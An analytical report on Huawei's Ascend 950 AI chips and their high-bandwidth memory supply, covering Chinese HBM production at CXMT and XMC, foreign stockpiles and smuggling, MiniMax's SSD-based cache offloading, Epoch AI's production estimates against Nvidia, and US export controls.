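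Whatever the number of stacks, Huawei can cut capacity by a third without reducing bandwidth if each stack has eight layers instead of twelve. Bandwidth depends on the wires leaving the stack, and an eight-layer stack can have as many wires as a twelve-layer one. The shorter stack also needs less DRAM and is easier to make. If each layer had a 95% success rate, 66% of eight-layer stacks would have no defects, compared with 54% of twelve-layer stacks. A shortage of good stacks would therefore explain the 96 GB version, though Huawei may have wanted a cheaper one.

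### Designing a memory and making it

In *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, 王 (2026) called both memories "independently designed" (自主设计). Like Xu's "proprietary", the phrase leaves open how much of the design is Huawei's. Huawei might only have set the capacity, speed and interface and ordered a part to match. It might also have designed the control circuits, the layer at the bottom of an HBM stack that connects the stack to the processor, or even the DRAM dies.

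A company that designs part of its memory may leave the manufacturing to others. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia is developing custom base layers for its HBM but still buys the HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Epoch AI's production estimates similarly assume that the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0 memory comes from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, or from smuggled foreign HBM3 and HBM3E. Smuggled stacks would work only if the 950DT accepts standard HBM. If HiZQ 2.0 has its own interface, they will not fit, and Huawei depends entirely on whoever makes the custom part. If they do fit, "HiZQ 2.0" may be little more than Huawei's name for HBM from several sources. Either way, "in-house" most plausibly means that Huawei controls the specification and some of the design, while another company makes the DRAM.

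### MiniMax M4 and the use of SSDs

Developers can also reduce the amount of fast memory they need. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released its M4 model on 3 December 2026 and runs it on the 950DT and other Chinese chips. 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua Daily Telegraph article, reported that each 950DT produced 1,589 tokens a second in decode while every user received 100 tokens a second. At those rates, each chip served about 16 users at once.

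MiniMax announced that this was three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a rival Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300. The Kimi figure, which must be about 530 tokens a second, came from SemiAnalysis. The M4 figure appears to be MiniMax's own, and *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* (Downing, 2026) attributes it to the company. In the headline, Downing claims only that the result is level with rival models on the GB300.

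The result is physically plausible. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion for each token, so 1,589 tokens a second require about 210 TFLOPS, a fifth of the top 950DT's FP8 rating. The model must run across many chips, since in FP8 its weights alone would fill 20 chips with 144 GB of memory each.

This is a poor comparison of the two chips, though, because both the models and the software differ. Software alone can make a larger difference than MiniMax reported. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. A fair test would run M4 on both chips with equally well-tuned software.

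The result does support MiniMax's method of saving memory. M4 uses sparse attention, so it reads only selected blocks of a conversation's cache for each new token. The company says its latest version of this technique cut the cache per token to a quarter of its previous size. A companion system, MFlashKV, moves most of the cache from HBM to solid-state drives (SSDs), which computers use for long-term storage. Only the most frequently used blocks and an index stay in HBM.

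SSDs are far slower than HBM, so the system has to identify the data it will need in advance. TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MFlashKV, shifting AI inference cache from HBM to SSDs* (2026) reports that MFlashKV selects blocks two model layers ahead and fetches them while the chip is still computing. In a test that replayed 768 simultaneous sessions, it achieved 99.3% of the throughput of a system that kept everything in HBM. Both systems took a median of 14.2 milliseconds per token, or about 70 tokens a second for each user. TechNode did not specify which accelerator MiniMax used.

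This saves memory capacity, which the 96 GB version of the 950DT lacks most. In the Llama example above, that chip ran out of memory at 15 users while most of its arithmetic units were idle. But Llama reads the whole cache for every token, and no SSD could supply it fast enough, so a developer has to build the model around the method, as MiniMax did. The weights also stay in HBM, so the chip still needs its 4 TB/s of bandwidth. SemiAnalysis describes DeepSeek V4 as also partly co-designed to run on Ascend.

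MiniMax puts the cost of storage at $1.25 per gigabyte on SSDs and $220 in HBM. The HBM figure looks too high for the memory alone, since it would make the HBM in a 144 GB 950DT worth almost $32,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the entire chip. Even at a tenth of MiniMax's figure, HBM would cost nearly 18 times as much as SSD storage, so the argument for moving the cache still holds. MFlashKV also runs on Nvidia's chips, so it does not by itself give Huawei an advantage, though it helps most where HBM is hardest to get.

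### Huawei's custom HBM paper for February 2027

Huawei will present a paper on 16 February 2027 at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC) in San Francisco that is the clearest public sign that it designs HBM at a deeper level. The paper's title describes a custom HBM with 64 channels, 4,096 data pins, built-in memory controllers and five wafers bonded together (quoted in 李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*).

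An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data pins and an HBM4 stack has 2,048. More pins let slower memory reach the same bandwidth. Each stack in a four-stack 950DT has to supply about 1 TB/s. A stack with 4,096 pins could do that at 2 gigabits a second per pin, a quarter of the speed that HBM3E would need. A wide interface would therefore suit a company that can get DRAM, but not the fastest DRAM.

Bonding the layers becomes the difficult step. Current HBM mostly joins its layers with tiny solder bumps. Huawei's design uses hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads directly and allows many more connections in the same area. It also bonds whole wafers before cutting them into stacks, so the manufacturer cannot discard bad dies before bonding. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of five-layer stacks will have no bad die. Capacity may be another weakness. Five layers hold less than the eight or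 twelve in current stacks unless each layer is unusually dense, and one of the five may contain the controllers instead of DRAM.

ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real silicon, as 李 notes, so Huawei must have working samples, though that is still a long way from mass production. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, found no indication of how close the design was to commercial use. The programme lists only a Huawei team in Shenzhen as authors, so the maker of the DRAM is unknown.

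王 found no established link between this design and the memories planned for the Ascend series. The design could be a version of HiZQ 2.0, a memory for a later Ascend, or a research project that never becomes a product. At the same conference, Samsung will present a 48 GB HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits a second per pin. With 2,048 pins, one such stack would deliver about 4.35 TB/s, more than the total memory bandwidth of a 950DT.

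## Memory supply, production volume and dependence on foreign HBM

Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that, in late November 2026, Huawei was shipping its own HBM without a named source and no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The first 950DTs therefore carry either memory from a small Chinese production run or foreign memory under Huawei's name.

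### From DRAM wafer to finished accelerator

HBM production starts with DRAM dies, and CXMT is the main Chinese candidate to make them. HBM needs larger and faster dies than ordinary memory, so more of them fail the test at the end of fabrication. In their SemiAnalysis article *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) assume that only 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass. A mature process of the same generation yields 85% to 90%.

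The second candidate is XMC (Wuhan Xinxin), which shares a parent group with the flash-memory maker YMTC. In 2024 XMC invited bids to build an HBM plant with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei, chip maker Wuhan Xinxin develop high bandwidth memory chips*. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that YMTC has been developing the vertical connections that HBM needs. YMTC also has years of experience bonding whole wafers for its flash memory, which would be its most useful contribution to a possible partnership with CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC partners with CXMT for HBM*.

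The next steps are to etch and fill the vertical holes, thin the wafers, and stack and bond the dies. The Korean manufacturers and Micron do this work themselves. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), reports that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for it in China. Dies can crack, warp or bond badly at this stage, and Wang and colleagues assume that 70% of the output survives. Multiplying this by the 35% yield from fabrication gives an overall yield of about 25%.

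The last step joins the finished stacks to the compute dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages for earlier Ascend chips worked. At that rate, about 20 of every 100 DRAM dies that CXMT makes for HBM would end up in a working accelerator. Failures at this step are the most expensive, because one bad joint can waste good compute dies and several good stacks.

Little of this supply chain is publicly documented. XMC's tender was public, and Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that JCET showed an HBM3E packaging design with 960 GB/s per stack at the Semicon China 2026 trade fair. Four such stacks would deliver 3.84 TB/s, close to the 950DT's 4 TB/s, but this does not prove that Huawei uses them. Wang and colleagues note that CXMT's stock-market prospectus does not mention HBM. The reported links between these companies and the 950DT come from analysts and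 unnamed sources.

### The foreign stockpile and smuggling

Huawei could make HBM-based chips in 2025 because China had stockpiled HBM before the US controls of December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate the stockpile at 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the rules' announcement and their enforcement. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them.

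Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks of stockpiled HBM left at the start of 2026, enough to make 280,000 more Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. This used up about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in the 20% of packages that fail.

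Smuggled HBM adds to this, but the amount is much less certain. Some Chinese companies buy HBM through foreign offices or partners in third countries, according to Wang and colleagues. Others import partly assembled modules, remove the HBM and put it in Chinese accelerators. Epoch AI estimates the volume from the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung chips that allegedly sell restricted HBM to China. It treats unusually high revenue as smuggling income and converts it to memory at $15 per gigabyte.

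By this method, the HBM smuggled in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs, and the HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 950DTs. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and the assumed price is a particular weakness. HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If smugglers charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough for only about 27,000 950DTs. But the method also misses any HBM that reaches China through other companies.

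### What CXMT has produced

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The following month, DIGITIMES reported in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* that CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026.

That plan slipped to the second half of the year, according to Wccftech. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably. They thought CXMT increasingly likely to skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities.

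In October, two unnamed people told Reuters that 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

None of these reports gives a stack count, so they don't show whether the 2025 forecast was right. But unless CXMT made far more HBM3 than the reports suggest, it probably fell short of 2 million stacks.

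The reports also don't explain where the memory in the first 950DTs came from. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a DRAM wafer and finishing the accelerator. The 950DTs that went into service in September would therefore contain DRAM from wafers started around April, well before the first reports of HBM3E production at CXMT.

Speed is a second difficulty. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's documentation lists four HBM stacks for the 950DT, so standard HBM3 would be too slow. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom interface, which could provide the missing speed. If they don't, the simplest explanation is that the early chips use foreign HBM3E.

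CXMT also has a financial reason to go slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM is in short supply worldwide. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, and its gross margin was 89.5%, according to the company's filing, as reported in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). Nearly all its sales are of ordinary memory.

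Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to about 30,000 of 350,000 by the end of 2026, partly because they assume the Chinese government will push the company to make more HBM. Investors may push for this too. Caixin Global's *Big questions loom as China's memory chipmakers prepare blockbuster IPOs* (2026) linked CXMT's ability to sustain a high valuation to a breakthrough in products such as HBM3.

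### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and assigns each group of chips a source of memory. The last two columns below are calculated from the chips' announced ratings.

| Chip and memory | Units | Share of units | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, no standard HBM | 750,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
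| 910C, foreign HBM | 430,000 | 29% | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Half the chips need no standard HBM, 34% depend on foreign HBM, and 16% use Chinese HBM. About two in three of the chips that use HBM therefore have foreign memory. Chips that depend on foreign HBM account for about 43% of the computing power and 44% of the bandwidth.

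The total is plausible but not yet confirmed. It matches a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. The figure for the 950PR comes from a shipping plan reported by Tom's Hardware, not from a count of chips.

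The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is the most important part of the estimate for judging Huawei's independence, but it depends on several uncertain inputs. Epoch AI takes CXMT's HBM wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the memory made from those wafers. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei, and that every 950DT shipped in 2026 is the 96 GB version.

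The table below changes one assumption at a time. The two yield rows assume the original figure is based on a yield of about 25%, as in Wang and colleagues' model.

| Changed assumption | 950DTs with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|
| None | 240,000 |
| Yield of 20% | 192,000 |
| Yield of 30% | 288,000 |
| Huawei gets half of CXMT's HBM | about 170,000 |
| 144 GB version, same amount of usable DRAM | 160,000 |
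| 144 GB version, with more failures in taller stacks | about 134,000 |
| CXMT makes HBM at its year-end rate all year, with no production delay | about 960,000 |

The last row matters most. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and then applies the five-month delay. Together, these adjustments cut the estimate by a factor of four. Both are reasonable for a company just starting to make HBM, but they make the result more sensitive to a few months' difference in timing than to any likely error in yield.

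Reporting from October and November suggests production ramped up late, so 240,000 looks somewhat high. That figure would require almost a million good stacks, which seems like too many for a company about to begin "limited production". If Huawei got only half as much Chinese HBM as Epoch AI assumes, and made up none of the shortfall, Chinese HBM would be in 9% of its chips and foreign HBM in 37%.

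Prices and orders also suggest scarcity. Reuters reported in September that Huawei and three Chinese competitors had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs complicated their efforts to increase production. Epoch AI's total of 320,000 950DTs fits the forecast of "hundreds of thousands" that an unnamed person gave Bloomberg. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 would take half of that total.

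### How the series changes the dependence

Huawei can make many more chips than its HBM supply allows because the 950PR, a chip for prefill, uses slower memory. In 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They dismissed slower memory such as LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale. Epoch AI's estimate includes only 750,000 chips with HBM, so the prediction about HBM still looks sound, but the chips with slower memory double the total.

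This works only as long as Huawei has enough chips for decode. In 2026, the 910C can do much of the decoding, since it has twice the 950PR's bandwidth. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile of HBM used in the 910C to run out during the year. The 950DT would then have to take over, and it needs better HBM than the stockpile contained.

Whether Huawei can do without foreign HBM will therefore become clear in 2027. The HBM-based chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate contain about 86 million gigabytes of HBM, 73% of it foreign. Suppose CXMT reaches 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and stays there throughout 2027, with the same yield. If Huawei's share of the output falls to 70%, as Epoch AI assumes, it would get about 87 million gigabytes, enough for about 900,000 950DTs with 96 GB each. That almost exactly matches the 2026 total, so Chinese HBM could replace the foreign supply. If CXMT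 reached that rate six months late, Huawei would have to ship fewer HBM-based chips in 2027, smuggle in more HBM or use less memory in each chip.

### Projections to 2028

Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia if it replaced foreign HBM with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI measures both companies' output in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100. It expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 using memory from all its sources, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce around 1 million a year by 2028, when Nvidia could be producing nearly 100 million.

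Epoch AI splits the gap into the amount of usable HBM and the computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

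The first row assumes that CXMT's HBM production grows to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and that yields improve. Even so, Nvidia's faster chips would cancel most of the benefit. By 2028, extra memory would help Huawei less than it does now, because each chip's computing power would increasingly be the limiting factor. Epoch AI's estimates have wide ranges, but the gap remains more than 20-fold even at their extremes.

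These figures exclude chips without HBM, so the 2026 comparison understates Huawei's position without foreign memory. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM together provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. That is four times the share from chips with Chinese HBM alone.

### The more optimistic case

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which is the more useful measure for decode. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output by this measure rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Epoch AI also calculates that the 950DT, at an assumed $20,000, offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000.

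CXMT could also expand faster than expected. Money is unlikely to be the main limit, because at its third-quarter margin the company earned a gross profit of about 106 billion yuan in three months, more than three times the 29.5 billion yuan it planned to raise from its listing. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors in November that capacity and yields had improved, according to Zhang, although he was describing its DRAM business as a whole. HBM yields have much more room to rise, and if CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70%, it would get almost three times as much HBM from the same wafers.

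Epoch AI tested a very favourable case for 2030, in which China makes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Even smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's, and it would cost more than $40 billion.

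Tian Feng, a former dean of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's industry research institute, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that comparisons of single chips miss the point because competition is moving to whole systems, and to cost, delivery and efficiency. Huawei's large clusters fit that argument, but every decode chip in a cluster needs HBM. The article quoting him also lists HBM among the remaining limits on Chinese output.

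Models that need less memory, such as MiniMax's M4, are a stronger reason for optimism. Epoch AI objects that the same techniques would help Nvidia. This matters if China wants to catch up with Nvidia, but much less if it wants to do without foreign HBM. If a model needs half as much HBM per user, China can serve twice as many users with the stacks it makes, whatever Nvidia does. China could therefore become largely independent of foreign HBM by the end of the decade and still have a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power.

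### Foreign tools and US controls

Chinese HBM also depends on foreign equipment. CXMT relies on imported lithography machines, which is a risk for investors, according to Caixin Global. US controls cover American tools, and some Japanese ones, that fill the vertical holes in a stack with metal. They cover the tools that etch those holes if they come from the American company Lam Research, but not if they come from its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron, according to Epoch AI. The controls do not cover most wafer-bonding, cutting and inspection tools.

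Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy leading equipment from Japan. The company can also run older bonding machines more slowly at little extra cost. The Chinese suppliers Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing replacement machines to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*.

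The US government could still tighten these rules. Patel and colleagues urged it to put CXMT on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies and did not include CXMT when they wrote. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* called for closing the gaps through which Chinese companies still obtained HBM and the tools to make it. *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving* (Liu, July 2026) described a US export threat to CXMT's listing. Stricter tool controls would hurt CXMT most while it is still expanding its HBM lines, because it needs new machines to convert ordinary DRAM capacity. They would have less effect on lines that are already equipped, though those would still need spare parts and servicing.
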